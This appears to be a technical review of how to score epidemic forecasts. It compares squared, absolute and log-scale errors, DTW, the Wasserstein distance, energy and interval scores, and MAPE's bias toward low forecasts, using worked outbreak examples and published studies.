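The double penalty for a mistimed peak is familiar to weather forecasters. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) describes how squared error penalizes a forecast twice for predicting a storm correctly except for its location.

In the ten-week outbreak, the late forecast is 130 cases too low over weeks 2 to 4 and 130 too high over weeks 6 to 8. Any wrong forecast with the right total must be too low in some weeks and too high in others. The flat forecast's errors are only 113 cases in each direction, so its MAE is lower.

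A forecast of no outbreak also avoids the double penalty, and it scores even better than the flat forecast. Predicting the background level of 10 cases every week gives a total that is 190 cases too low over the season, and the forecast is never too high. Its MAE is 19, compared with 22.6 for the flat forecast and 26 for the late one. Its root mean squared error (RMSE) is also lower than the late forecast's, at 33.9 compared with 40.2.

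People who forecast household electricity use have found the same thing. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes a forecast that gets the height and length of a peak right but places it half an hour early. A flat forecast can have a lower absolute error than this one.

Both halves of the double penalty can reflect real problems. A hospital that hired nurses according to the late forecast would have had too few in week 4 and paid idle ones in week 6. The more serious complaint is that the late forecast ranks below the forecast of 10 cases a week, even though only the late forecast would have shown in week 1 that an outbreak was coming and how high it would go.

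### How late is worse than no epidemic?

For a bell-shaped epidemic, we can calculate the delay at which predicting nothing would have scored better. Let the observed curve have a standard deviation of s weeks, so that about two-thirds of the cases fall within s weeks of the peak. Let E be the sum of its squared weekly counts. The forecast is the same curve, d weeks late. Expanding the square gives

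Σ(x − y)² = Σx² + Σy² − 2Σxy

The first two sums both equal E. Multiplying two equal bell curves that are d weeks apart gives another bell curve, centred halfway between them, and Σxy comes to E·exp(−d²/4s²). (This treats the weekly sum as an integral, which is accurate enough unless the epidemic is only a week or two wide.) The squared error of the late forecast is therefore

2E(1 − exp(−d²/4s²))

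A forecast with the right timing but half the height is too low by half the observed count every week, so its squared error is E/4. A forecast of no cases has a squared error of E. Setting the formula equal to each of these gives the delays that produce the same squared error. The absolute error has a similar formula, 2N(2Φ(d/2s) − 1), where N is the total number of cases and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Halving the height gives an absolute error of N/2, and forecasting no cases gives N.

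| Delay that costs as much as | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the height | 0.73s | 0.64s |
| Predicting no epidemic | 1.67s | 1.35s |
| Halving the height, if s is 3 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| Predicting no epidemic, if s is 3 weeks | 5.0 weeks | 4.0 weeks |

Absolute error therefore penalizes delays slightly more than squared error does, relative to these two other mistakes. Delays also matter much more in narrow epidemics. The ten-week outbreak, measured above its background level, has an s of only 0.92 weeks, so the no-epidemic forecast has the lower squared error once the delay exceeds about a week and a half. The formula gives a squared error of about 16,000 for the late forecast, close to the actual 16,200.

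The squared error also levels off. When s is 3 weeks, a forecast that is 12 weeks late already has 98% of the largest possible squared error, 2E, so one that is 20 weeks late has almost the same error.

A forecaster who expects to get the date wrong can lower the squared error by predicting a smaller epidemic. Multiplying the forecast height by a makes the squared error E(1 + a² − 2aρ), where ρ = exp(−d²/4s²). This error is lowest when a = ρ. For a peak forecast five weeks early or late, ρ is one half. Halving the forecast then lowers the squared error from E to 0.75E, even though the height is now wrong as well as the date.

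Subich and colleagues derive the same rule for weather and show that it affects real forecasts. Developers usually train AI weather models to minimise squared error, so the models learn to smooth away features they can't place exactly. One such model, GraphCast, predicted Hurricane Ian's position reasonably well five days ahead but made the storm much too weak.

Smoothing both epidemic curves before comparing them helps only a little. A five-week moving average widens a curve from an s of 3 weeks to about 3.3, which raises the no-epidemic threshold from 5.0 to 5.5 weeks. Meteorologists use a related idea in neighbourhood scores, which compare how much of the surrounding area had rain in the forecast and in the observations. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* (2026) finds that two of these scores still favour more uniform forecasts to some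 extent.

The other families of measures respond quite differently to a delay. The table assumes the same bell-shaped curve with no background cases, and c is the fixed penalty that move-split-merge, an edit distance, applies for each stretch of the time axis.

| Measure | Short delay of d weeks | Very long delay | Half the height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Ed²/2s² | levels off at 2E | E/4 |
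| Absolute error | 0.8Nd/s | levels off at 2N | N/2 |
| City block distance between shares | 0.8d/s | levels off at 2 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | d | d | 0 |
| DTW without a window | 0 | 0, with enough quiet weeks | less than N/2 |
| DTW with a window | 0 within the window | up to 2N | less than N/2 |
| Move-split-merge | 2cd | levels off, at 2N or less | N/2 or less |
| Peak week and peak height | d weeks, no height error | d weeks, no height error | no timing error, 50% height error |

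Only the Wasserstein distance and the error in the peak week keep growing as the delay increases, and neither is affected by the missing half of the cases.

### When the week is uncertain

DTW seems to remedy the double penalty, but it causes problems when forecasters choose what to submit to get the best score.

Suppose all 100 cases in an outbreak will occur in a single week of a nine-week season. The forecaster knows this, but thinks weeks 4, 5 and 6 are equally likely. The table gives the expected error of several forecasts, summed over the nine weeks.

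| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Wasserstein (weeks) | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 cases in each of weeks 4, 5 and 6 | 6,667 | 133 | 0.89 | 133 |
| No cases | 10,000 | 100 | undefined | 100 |
| 100 cases in week 5 | 13,333 | 133 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 100 cases in week 4 | 13,333 | 133 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 cases in week 8 | 20,000 | 200 | 3.00 | 0 |

Expected squared error is lowest for the average of the three possible curves, a low plateau that the forecaster knows won't happen. Expected absolute error is lowest for the median in each week, which is zero throughout because each week has only a one in three chance of any cases.

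A pulse in week 5 scores best under the Wasserstein distance, which is probably the forecast most people would want from a forecaster who had to name one week. DTW gives a perfect score to a pulse in any week from 2 to 8. Like any measure that doesn't penalise timing errors, it gives forecasters no reason to forecast the timing, and a forecaster who knows that week 8 is wrong can choose it without getting a worse score.

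A one-week window would restore some of that reason, since week 5 is the only week within a week of all three possibilities. But it works here because its width happens to suit the forecaster's uncertainty. With a two-week window, weeks 4, 5 and 6 would all get perfect scores again.

Le Guen and Thome (2019), in *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models*, provide evidence that this happens in practice. They trained neural networks on three kinds of data: artificial series with a sudden step, electrocardiograms and road traffic. Some networks learned to minimise squared error, some a smooth version of DTW, and some a combined measure called DILATE. DILATE is a weighted sum of two terms:

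α × (smooth DTW) + (1 − α) × (timing error)

To find the timing error, they take the best DTW matching and add up the squared distances in time between partners, divided by the square of the series length. The average timing errors, multiplied by ten, were as follows for the simpler of their two kinds of network:

| Data | Trained on squared error | Trained on DTW | Trained on DILATE |
|---|---|---|---|
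| Artificial steps | 15.3 | 26.9 | 13.8 |
| Electrocardiograms | 7.6 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Traffic | 16.8 | 27.4 | 16.7 |

The networks trained on DTW produced sharp, well-shaped curves but often placed them at the wrong time. On the electrocardiograms, their timing error was five times that of the networks trained on squared error. The more complex networks showed the same pattern. None of the data are epidemic curves, but the results match what the pulse example predicts.

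DILATE improved the timing, but on the traffic data the simpler network's squared error was three times as high as when it was trained on squared error. Someone also has to choose α, which again determines how heavily timing errors count. Le Guen and Thome used 0.5 for two of the data sets and 0.8 for traffic.

### Scores that keep the doubt about the date

The forecaster in the pulse example can submit all three possible curves instead of choosing one, because the energy score compares a whole set of simulated curves with the observed one. This honest forecast has an expected energy score of 47, compared with 82 for the plateau, 94 for a pulse in week 5, and 100 for the forecast of no cases. A late peak is therefore penalized less if the forecaster said it might be late, which seems appropriate.

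Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, tested a very similar example, in which a person showers every morning at six, seven or eight o'clock and the task is to predict the resulting peak in electricity use. By MAE or RMSE, predicting no shower at all scores better than predicting one at seven every day. They then compared the true distribution with seven other probabilistic forecasts, and the energy score reliably identified the true one.

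One of the seven gave the correct probability of a peak for each hour but treated the hours as independent, so it predicted no shower on 30% of mornings and three showers on 4%. As with the high and low curves, scoring each hour separately couldn't distinguish it from the truth. The energy score could, but only with many simulations. For most of the alternatives, 16 curves per forecast were far too few for a stable result, and some needed about a thousand or more. This could be a practical problem for forecasting hubs that collect a limited number of curves from each team.

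Evaluators can also score the total over neighbouring weeks, even when forecasters submit a single curve. In the pulse example, the total for weeks 4 to 6 is certain to be 100. If the absolute error of that total is added to the weekly absolute errors, the score for forecasting no cases rises from 100 to 200, while the scores for the plateau and the pulse in week 5 stay at 133. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for probabilistic forecasts. A proper score remains proper when applied to a total or another summary of the curve, and evaluators can combine several such scores. The analyst still has to choose how many weeks to add up, but can base that choice on a decision, such as the length of a staffing contract.

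### Epidemic forecasts with good errors and bad peaks

Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, measured both the RMSE and the peak errors of the same influenza forecasts. They were introducing a model called EpiNode, which combines neural networks with equations for how people catch a disease, recover and lose immunity. The data were weekly figures for influenza-like illness in the US from mid-2022 to mid-2025. In their main comparison, for one region, the models trained on the earlier part of the series and forecast the rest. Seven of the nine models had these results:

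| Model | RMSE | Error in peak week | Error in peak height |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiNode | 0.0093 | 0 | −0.018 |
| KAN-ODEs | 0.0209 | +28 | −0.055 |
| ARIMA | 0.0216 | +28 | −0.057 |
| EARTH | 0.0219 | +28 | −0.060 |
| LSTM | 0.0224 | +3 | −0.038 |
| LatentODE | 0.0228 | +28 | −0.059 |
| EINN-SEIRm | 0.0425 | +3 | −0.018 |

KAN-ODEs had the second-lowest RMSE of all nine models, but its peak was 28 weeks late. Four models in the table, and a fifth outside it, all had an error of exactly 28 weeks, which is suspicious. Their predicted peaks were also much too low. These forecasts were probably nearly flat or drifted slowly, so their highest week fell near the end of the period. If so, "28 weeks late" means that they predicted no recognisable peak.

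EINN-SEIRm had the worst RMSE but, on average, placed the peak only three weeks late and estimated its height about as closely as EpiNode did. The average timing error makes the model look better than it was, because its predicted peak week varied by about 13 weeks between training runs. LSTM's varied almost as much. On artificial data with repeated waves, LSTM had the second-worst RMSE of the nine models but an average peak timing error of zero.

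Su and colleagues conclude that several models with competitive RMSEs fail to capture the peak. Models that overestimate growth tend to peak too early, and those that dampen transmission too much tend to peak too late. However, EpiNode was best on both RMSE and peak timing, so a model can do well on both. The influenza comparison shows that a forecast can have the second-best RMSE and still have a useless peak, but it covers only the largest peak in one region's test period, which is too little to establish how often RMSE is misleading.

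Srivastava, Singh and Lee (2022) start from a similar complaint in *Shape-based Evaluation of Epidemic Forecasts*. A model that always predicts level cases can have a lower MAE than one that correctly predicts every surge but overestimates its size, even though the second model tells the public more about what is coming.

Their alternative describes each four-week forecast by how closely it resembles six basic shapes: a surge, a steady increase, a curve near its peak, a curve past its peak, a steady decrease and a flat line. They measure resemblance to the first five shapes by correlation, which they reduce when the forecast changes little from week to week. They calculate the same six measures for the four observed weeks. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors, and ranges from −1 to 1 (best).

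They applied this to forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in US states. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub had combined the teams' forecasts by taking a mean or median for each week. Srivastava and colleagues instead averaged the six shape numbers of the individual forecasts. For cases, averaging the shapes scored 0.57 and the hub's combination 0.40. When the trend was changing, the scores were 0.42 and −0.03, so the hub's combined forecast did not indicate the shape of the next four weeks. For deaths at such times, the scores were 0.77 and 0.55.

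Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the individual models often contained the information about a turning point and that taking their mean or median lost it. In the pulse example, if three teams each predict a single pulse of 100 cases, in weeks 4, 5 and 6 respectively, the median for every week is zero, although all three expect an outbreak.

The comparison favours their method somewhat, because they averaged the forecasts using the same six numbers that they used for scoring. The result also gives only the shape of the curve. A health department could learn from it that a surge is likely, but not whether to expect 50 patients or 5,000.

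### Reporting timing and size separately

Hydrologists and meteorologists have developed several ways to measure separately how far a feature has moved and how much its size differs.

Ehret and Zehe (2011), in *Series distance*, wanted a measure for river flow that would agree with what an expert sees when comparing two curves. Seibert, Ehret and Zehe (2016), in *Disentangling timing and amplitude errors in streamflow simulations*, describe an improved version. It works in four steps:

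1. Find the floods in each series and pair them up. A flood without a partner counts as a miss or a false alarm.
2. Divide each flood into rising and falling parts, ignoring small wiggles.
3. Match points on a rise only with points on a rise, and points on a fall only with points on a fall, in order.
4. For each matched pair, record the difference in time and the difference in flow.

This would give the late forecast a two-week delay and no error in size. The half-height forecast would have errors only in size. The flat forecast has no rise to match, so it would count as having missed the outbreak. DILATE's timing term handles the flat forecast worse. The best DTW matching for a flat line pairs each week with itself, so its timing error is zero. For the half-height forecast, DTW matches the forecast peak with several observed weeks, so its timing error is larger than the flat forecast's even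 though its peak is perfectly timed. Le Guen and Thome say the timing term is meaningful only together with the shape term.

Seibert and colleagues also used past errors to draw uncertainty ranges around simulated flows, using six years of data from a small Alpine catchment. Ranges that included both timing and size errors were wider and performed worse statistically than ranges based on ordinary errors in flow. Allowing for a possible shift in time spreads the range over the neighbouring hours, including hours when the flow is steady. Separating the two errors helped diagnose the model but didn't automatically improve its forecasts.

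*A displacement and amplitude score employing an optical flow technique* (Keil and Craig, 2009) separates errors in position from errors in intensity, then combines them into one score. Its program stretches and shifts the forecast rain map until it resembles the observed one, then records how far the rain had to move and what difference in intensity remains. If two areas of rain are further apart than a maximum search distance, the program doesn't match them, and the forecast has both a miss and a false alarm.

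Keil and Craig put kilometres and rainfall on one scale by treating a displacement of exactly the maximum distance as equal to the error from an unmatched pair. This avoids the sudden jump that a DTW window produces. If we applied the principle to absolute errors on an epidemic curve, an unmatched pair would have an error of 2N. With a maximum of eight weeks and a penalty proportional to the delay, a forecast two weeks late would receive the same penalty as one that halved the height, and a forecast four weeks late the same as one that predicted no epidemic. The maximum distance therefore determines the penalty for a delay, and whoever chooses it should be able to explain the choice.

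*Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) describes an electricity forecasting competition that scored the height, hour and shape of each day's peak separately, without combining the scores. To score shape, the organisers divided each curve by its own peak and added up the absolute differences within two hours of the observed peak. Doing the same for the ten-week outbreak, with weeks instead of hours, gives 2.1 for the late forecast and 1.8 for the very late one. A shape score can therefore still depend on timing. The very late forecast does better here because its peak lies outside the window, so only the late forecast incurs the double penalty.

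Subich and colleagues take a different approach, which keeps the full penalty for displacement and removes only the reward for shrinking the forecast. If Eₓ and E are the sums of squares of the forecast and observed curves, and ρ measures how well the curves line up, the squared error is

(√Eₓ − √E)² + 2√(EₓE)(1 − ρ)

Shrinking the forecast reduces the second term. Replacing √(EₓE) with the larger of Eₓ and E prevents this. If the forecast for a bell-shaped epidemic is five weeks late, halving the forecast's height then raises the error from E to 1.25E instead of lowering it to 0.75E.

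The new measure adds up separate calculations for large and small weather patterns. After further training with it, GraphCast could represent weather patterns as small as about 160 km, compared with 1,250 km before. It also forecast stronger, more realistic tropical cyclones, and their positions were as accurate as before. An epidemic curve for one season may not divide so naturally into large and small patterns, so the method would need testing on epidemic data.

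### What the decision can tolerate

How much a mistimed peak matters depends on what people do with the forecast. In an example from flood protection, Seibert and colleagues note that people defending a dike need to know how high the water will rise, while reservoir operators need to know when it will arrive.

We can make a similar comparison in the ten-week outbreak for a hospital that follows each of the four forecasts exactly. In the first two rows of the table, the hospital hires staff for one week at a time, and its losses are measured in staff places, with one place needed for each patient. In the third row, it receives one treatment kit for each forecast case. Unused kits can be kept for later, and patients wait if there are none, so the loss is the total number of weeks that patients wait. In the last row, the hospital buys enough beds for the forecast peak before the season starts.

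| Decision and cost | Half-height | Flat | Late | Very late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly staff, a missing place as bad as an idle one | 145 | 226 | 260 | 360 |
| Weekly staff, a missing place ten times as bad | 1,450 | 1,243 | 1,430 | 1,980 |
| Kits that keep, in patient-weeks of waiting | 940 | 339 | 380 | 760 |
| Beds for the peak, number missing | 50 | 71 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the total absolute error, which is the right measure if the hospital can't move staff from one week to another and having too many staff is as bad as having too few. For most hospitals, having too few is much worse. If a missing place is more than about nine times as bad as an idle one, the late forecast is more useful than the half-height one.

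If supplies can be stored, the harm keeps growing with the delay, as the Wasserstein distance does. Patients wait twice as long in total under the very late forecast as under the late one. But the half-height forecast is the worst, because half the kits never arrive, and the Wasserstein distance does not measure that shortage.

The number of beds needed at the peak doesn't depend on when the peak occurs. DTW, which doesn't penalize a delay at all, is therefore reasonable for deciding how many beds to provide, though comparing the two peak heights is simpler.

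The flat forecast does surprisingly well in the middle two rows. A steady supply of staff or kits is a tolerable plan for a short outbreak if the total is right. But a flat forecast would not help with decisions that need a date, such as when to postpone planned operations or finish a vaccination campaign.

Early and late forecasts also have different consequences for such decisions. Vaccinating two weeks too soon may waste a little protection, but vaccinating two weeks after the peak is too late for most of the people it could have helped. Squared error, absolute error and the Wasserstein distance penalize a forecast equally for being two weeks early or two weeks late, provided the whole outbreak stays within the season. DILATE's timing term can penalize late forecasts more heavily, as Le Guen and Thome note, and so can the Swedish Similarity Error.

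## Should errors be counted in cases or as ratios?

If a forecaster predicts 50 admissions and 100 patients arrive, the hospital is 50 beds short. If the forecaster predicts 5 admissions and 10 patients arrive, it is 5 beds short. The first error is ten times as large when counted in cases, but the two errors are equal as ratios because both forecasts were half the observed count.

Errors in cases suit most people who act on a forecast, since they hire nurses and open beds in whole numbers. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, likewise argue that a percentage error doesn't show how much money a company with the wrong stock loses on extra inventory or missed sales. But when errors are counted in cases, large places and peak weeks dominate the average.

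Ratios suit epidemics because they grow by multiplication. Each infected person infects some number of others, so a forecaster who slightly misjudges transmission will soon be wrong by a large factor. But ratios give a lot of weight to weeks with few cases, and small counts vary a lot by chance relative to their size. A forecaster who correctly expects an average of 4 cases will see 2 or fewer about a quarter of the time, if the cases occur independently.

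### An error in the growth rate

Suppose there are y₀ cases now and they grow at an average rate of r per week, so that the count after t weeks is y₀·exp(rt). A forecaster who assumes a rate of r + ε makes an error of

- y₀·exp(rt)·[exp(εt) − 1] in cases
- εt in the logarithm of the count.

The table starts from 100 cases and a true rate of 0.3, with one forecaster assuming 0.4 and another 0.2.

| Weeks ahead | Observed | Error, rate too high | Error, rate too low | Log error of either |
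|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | +14 | −13 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 182 | +40 | −33 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 332 | +163 | −109 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1,102 | +1,351 | −607 | 0.8 |

The log error grows by 0.1 with each week of horizon, which equals the error in the growth rate. For the higher forecast, the error in cases is about 95 times as large at eight weeks as at one week. At eight weeks it is also more than twice the lower forecast's error, although both forecasters misjudged the growth rate equally. The log scale is therefore better for judging which model represents transmission best.

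### The four forecasts on a log scale

The mean absolute log error is the average of |ln x(t) − ln y(t)| over the weeks. The half-height forecast is wrong by a factor of two every week, so it scores ln 2, or 0.69. The late forecast is wrong by a factor of five in four weeks and by a factor of two in two weeks, so it scores 0.78. The last column shows the forecast of no outbreak, with 10 cases every week.

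| Measure | Half-height | Late | Flat | Very late | No outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute log error | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.69 |
| Mean absolute error (cases) | 14.5 | 26 | 22.6 | 36 | 19 |

The late forecast has a smaller error than the flat one on the log scale. The flat forecast is nearly three times too high in each of the five quiet weeks, which account for 63% of its log error but only 42% of its error in cases.

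Taking logarithms changes how much each week's error counts, but it doesn't remove the double penalty, because each week's forecast is still compared only with that week's observation. The no-outbreak forecast still beats the late one and even narrowly beats the half-height one (0.691 to 0.693).

### Scoring the logarithms of a probabilistic forecast

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) proposes taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the observation before calculating the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) or the weighted interval score (WIS). Forecasters don't need to submit anything new, because the logarithm of a 95% quantile is the 95% quantile of the logarithm. The forecaster who predicted 80 patients, with intervals of 60 to 100 and 30 to 150, had a WIS of 22.4 when 120 arrived, which becomes 0.24 on the log scale.

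For small errors, the log error is close to a percentage error. Bosse and colleagues find that it follows symmetric percentage error most closely, even when the forecast is wrong by a factor of two or three. For larger factors, the log error keeps growing while symmetric percentage error levels off, so the late and half-height forecasts tied on symmetric MAPE but not on log error.

Taking logarithms also makes scores from large and small places comparable. If the forecast distribution is correct and roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the expected CRPS is σ/√π. When σ is 20% of the mean, that is 113 cases for a mean of 1,000 and 5.6 cases for a mean of 50. On the log scale, both scores are about 0.11. Logarithms even out the scores when the standard deviation is proportional to the expected count. If the variance is proportional to it instead, as with independent cases, a square root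 works better.

Scores calculated from logarithms depend on the base. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* calculates WIS from base-10 logarithms of viral activity, so a forecast that is off by a factor of two has an error of 0.30, instead of the 0.69 it would have with natural logarithms.

Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every forecast and observation before taking logarithms. They say that adding a constant a makes little difference to counts above 5a and almost none to counts above 50a. But the choice of constant can change rankings. In the ten-week outbreak, adding 1 puts the half-height forecast ahead of the no-outbreak one, with scores of 0.64 and 0.66, and adding more than about 20 puts the flat forecast back ahead of the late one. A very large constant gives nearly the same relative weights as scoring in cases. With a constant of 0.001,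 the smallest European countries had the most influence on the average.

A cautious forecast in a quiet period can also score badly on a log scale if its interval includes zero, because a range of 0 to 20 cases is narrow in cases but very wide in logs. Bosse and colleagues suggest that adding 10 instead of 1 to the counts before taking logs could help.

### Why dividing by the observed count is different

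The WIS is still proper when it is computed on log-transformed counts. The forecaster is then predicting the logarithm of the count, and the best strategy is still to state honest probabilities for it. The same holds for any transformation that evaluators fix without using the forecasts or anything unknown on the forecast date. They can therefore divide counts by population, or by the last count available to the forecaster.

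Dividing the finished score by the observed count y rewards forecasters for stating probabilities that differ from their beliefs. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if evaluators multiply a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, a forecaster with true beliefs g(y) gets the best expected score by stating probabilities proportional to w(y)g(y). Dividing by the observed count is the case where w(y) = 1/y.

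If the evaluator divides the CRPS by the observed count, the forecaster who thought 50, 60 and 190 cases equally likely does best to state probabilities of 48%, 40% and 13%. These give an expected score of 0.23, compared with 0.32 for the honest forecast. The forecaster gains by understating the probability of the large outbreak, because dividing by 190 shrinks the penalty if that outbreak happens.

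CRPS on the log scale also contains a division, but in a different place:

∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² (1/x) dx

Here each possible count x gets weight 1/x, whatever the outcome. The formula is an example of the threshold-weighted CRPS, which Lerch and colleagues recommend for emphasising part of the range. An evaluator worried about overcrowding could instead give weight only to counts above a hospital's capacity, and the score would still be proper.

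Leaving out weeks because of their observed counts gives them a weight of zero. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* drops points with no or very few hospitalisations from its rankings to avoid bias. This is understandable, since small counts can distort ratios, but the selection can favour forecasters who exaggerate. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of an ideal forecaster's predictions. The extremist's mean absolute error was 2.51 overall, against 0.64 for the ideal forecaster, but among the largest 5% of outcomes it was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35. Selecting weeks by the last count known on the forecast date would avoid this problem.

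Whether the logarithm is taken before or after scoring also matters. Bosse and colleagues show that taking the logarithm of a finished CRPS makes it improper and rewards forecasts that are slightly too narrow. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus forecasts, reports "relative WIS on the log scale", which is the logarithm of the ratio of one model's WIS to a baseline's. The errors in that ratio are still on the original scale, so this is not a score of logged counts.

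### Does percentage error favour low forecasts?

Armstrong and Collopy object that mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) penalizes forecasts that are too high more heavily than ones that are too low, because only a forecast that is too high can have an error above 100%.

Tabataba and colleagues disagree. Forecasts of half and one and a half times the observed count both have an error of 50%, which they consider fair. They see symmetric MAPE as the biased measure, because it favours high forecasts. When 100 cases occur, a forecast of 50 has a symmetric error of 67%, while a forecast of 150 has a symmetric error of 40%.

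Both are right about the arithmetic, but the useful test is what an uncertain forecaster should report to get the lowest expected error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, provides the answer. If outcome y has probability f(y), the expected percentage error of a forecast x is

Σ |x − y| · f(y)/y

The expected relative error is an expected absolute error in which each outcome y has the weight f(y)/y instead of f(y). The median minimises expected absolute error, so the best forecast is the median of the reweighted distribution. Dividing by y shifts weight from high outcomes to low ones, so this median is never above the ordinary median and is often below it.

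Suppose a forecaster thinks 40, 80 and 120 cases are equally likely. The mean and the median are both 80, but when each count is weighted by its reciprocal, as MAPE effectively does, 40 has 55% of the weight and becomes the median. Reporting 40 gives an expected percentage error of 39%, compared with 44% for reporting 80. MAPE therefore favours low forecasts, as Armstrong and Collopy said, even though its penalties are symmetric around any one observed count.

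MAPE's bias toward low forecasts grows with uncertainty. If the logarithm of the count is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the forecast that minimizes expected MAPE is exp(−σ²) times the median. With σ = 0.5, that is 22% below the median. In an extreme simulation by Gneiting, one forecaster always predicted 0.05 for a volatile asset price whose long-run average was 1. That forecaster's MAPE was about one-eighteenth that of a statistician who knew the process and predicted its true mean each day.

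The bias also affects the choice between models. In *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, Tofallis finds that MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low, and recommends the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to observed value instead. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median whether it is measured in cases or in logarithms, so a forecaster who reports the median has no reason to change it when the evaluator switches from one to the other.

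Tabataba and colleagues' complaint about symmetric MAPE also applies to log error. If 100 cases are observed, forecasts of 50 and 150 both miss by 50 cases, but their log errors are 0.69 and 0.41. This difference follows from treating halving and doubling as equally bad.

### Averaging over places of different size

The scale often matters more for an average than for a single forecast. Bosse and colleagues compared the two scales using seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which forecast cases and deaths in 32 places from March 2021 to December 2022. They first removed about 13% of the observations as anomalies, along with a few wildly wrong forecasts.

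For a given place and date, the models mostly ranked the same on both scales. Their average scores differed considerably, and more so at longer horizons. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, when the median was ten times as high, the WIS was about 7.5 times as high. Different weeks also dominated the scores on the two scales. In Germany, forecasts that kept rising past the peak of May 2022 contributed heavily to the score in cases, while forecasts that missed the upswing of July 2021 mattered much more on the log scale.

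The hub's combined forecast ranked first whether errors were measured as counts or as ratios. The ILM-EKF model's case forecasts did better on the log scale because their overestimates counted for less. The baseline did worse on that scale because it often gave a substantial probability to zero.

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* also gives both scores. The same five models led on both scales in each season, but some others moved a long way in 2022–23:

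| Model | Relative WIS, admissions | Relative WIS, logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| CEPH-Rtrend_fluH | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | 1.88 | 0.82 |

JHU_IDD-CovidSP went from last of 18 to sixth, and from much worse than the baseline to clearly better. Its median forecasts missed by 175 admissions on average, compared with 80 for the baseline, presumably because of some very large errors where counts were high. CEPH-Rtrend_fluH moved the other way and fell behind the baseline. The evaluation's text reports no change in the 2021–22 rankings, but its table shows two models moving from just behind the baseline to just ahead of it.

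More recent evaluations don't always give both. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, score CDC's combined forecasts in admissions only. For 2024–25, the average WIS of the standard combination was 2,828 for the whole country and 75 for a state or territory. The study sensibly keeps the two apart, because in a simple average over the nation and 52 states and territories, the national forecast alone would supply about 42% of the total. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) reports both errors in admissions and MAPE, though MAPE favours low forecasts.

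Even without a national total, a few series can determine the result of a comparison. Armstrong and Collopy describe a forecasting competition in which five of 1,001 series dominated the ranking by root mean squared error (RMSE). When they ranked forecasting methods on separate small samples of economic series, the rankings from different samples had an average correlation of only 0.20 by RMSE, against 0.50 by MAPE. A health agency that compares models by RMSE over a dozen regions could easily find that a different model ranks best over another dozen.

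Whether large places should dominate the score is partly a question of values. Bracher and colleagues have defended giving them more weight because it directs attention to where the public health burden is greatest. Bosse and colleagues answer that decision-makers may care just as much about when low numbers start to rise. They recommend using log scores alongside scores in cases, and suggest that users could combine the two with their own weights.

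### Scaling by what matters locally

Neither case counts nor ratios account for how many patients a place can handle. Suppose two hospitals each expect 80 patients and receive 100. Both have the same error, 20 patients, and the same ratio. But if one has 10 beds beyond the 80 it expected to fill and the other has 200, only the first runs out of beds.

The weighted contextual interval score addresses this by scaling errors according to what matters to the forecast's users in each place. Dividing by the number of spare beds, for example, would give the first hospital an error of 2.0 and the second an error of 0.1. WIS stays proper when divided by a number like this, as long as evaluators fix the number before they know the outcome. The number is hard to get for every place, since surveillance data include how many patients arrived but not how many the hospital could have taken.

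## What the surveys of distance measures show, and whether it applies to forecasts

Computer scientists have compared distance measures on a far larger scale than epidemiologists have, testing dozens of measures since 2008 on up to 128 collections of time series. Their results are a reasonable guide to choosing a measure for finding past outbreaks that resemble the present one, but a poor guide to choosing one for scoring forecasts, because the tests did not assess how well a measure does that.

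### Labelling a series by its nearest neighbour

Most of these comparisons test distance measures with one-nearest-neighbour classification. Each series in a collection belongs to a known class, such as normal or abnormal heartbeats, and the researchers split the collection into a training set and a test set. A program then gives each test series the label of the training series closest to it under the distance measure. The accuracy is the share of test series labelled correctly. The method has no settings of its own, so differences in accuracy come from the distance measure.

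The collections come from the public UCR archive, which holds sensor readings, motion capture, electrocardiograms, outlines of leaves and fish converted to series, and simulated data. It apparently has no epidemic curves.

*Experimental Comparison of Representation Methods and Distance Measures for Time Series Data* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2010) extended a 2008 comparison and tested nine measures, some in several variants, on 38 collections. Dynamic time warping (DTW) was clearly more accurate than Euclidean distance, and limiting the warping with a window did not make it less accurate. Several edit distances were also more accurate than Euclidean distance, but only about as accurate as DTW, despite their developers' stronger claims. Wang and colleagues found no measure that was better than the others in general.

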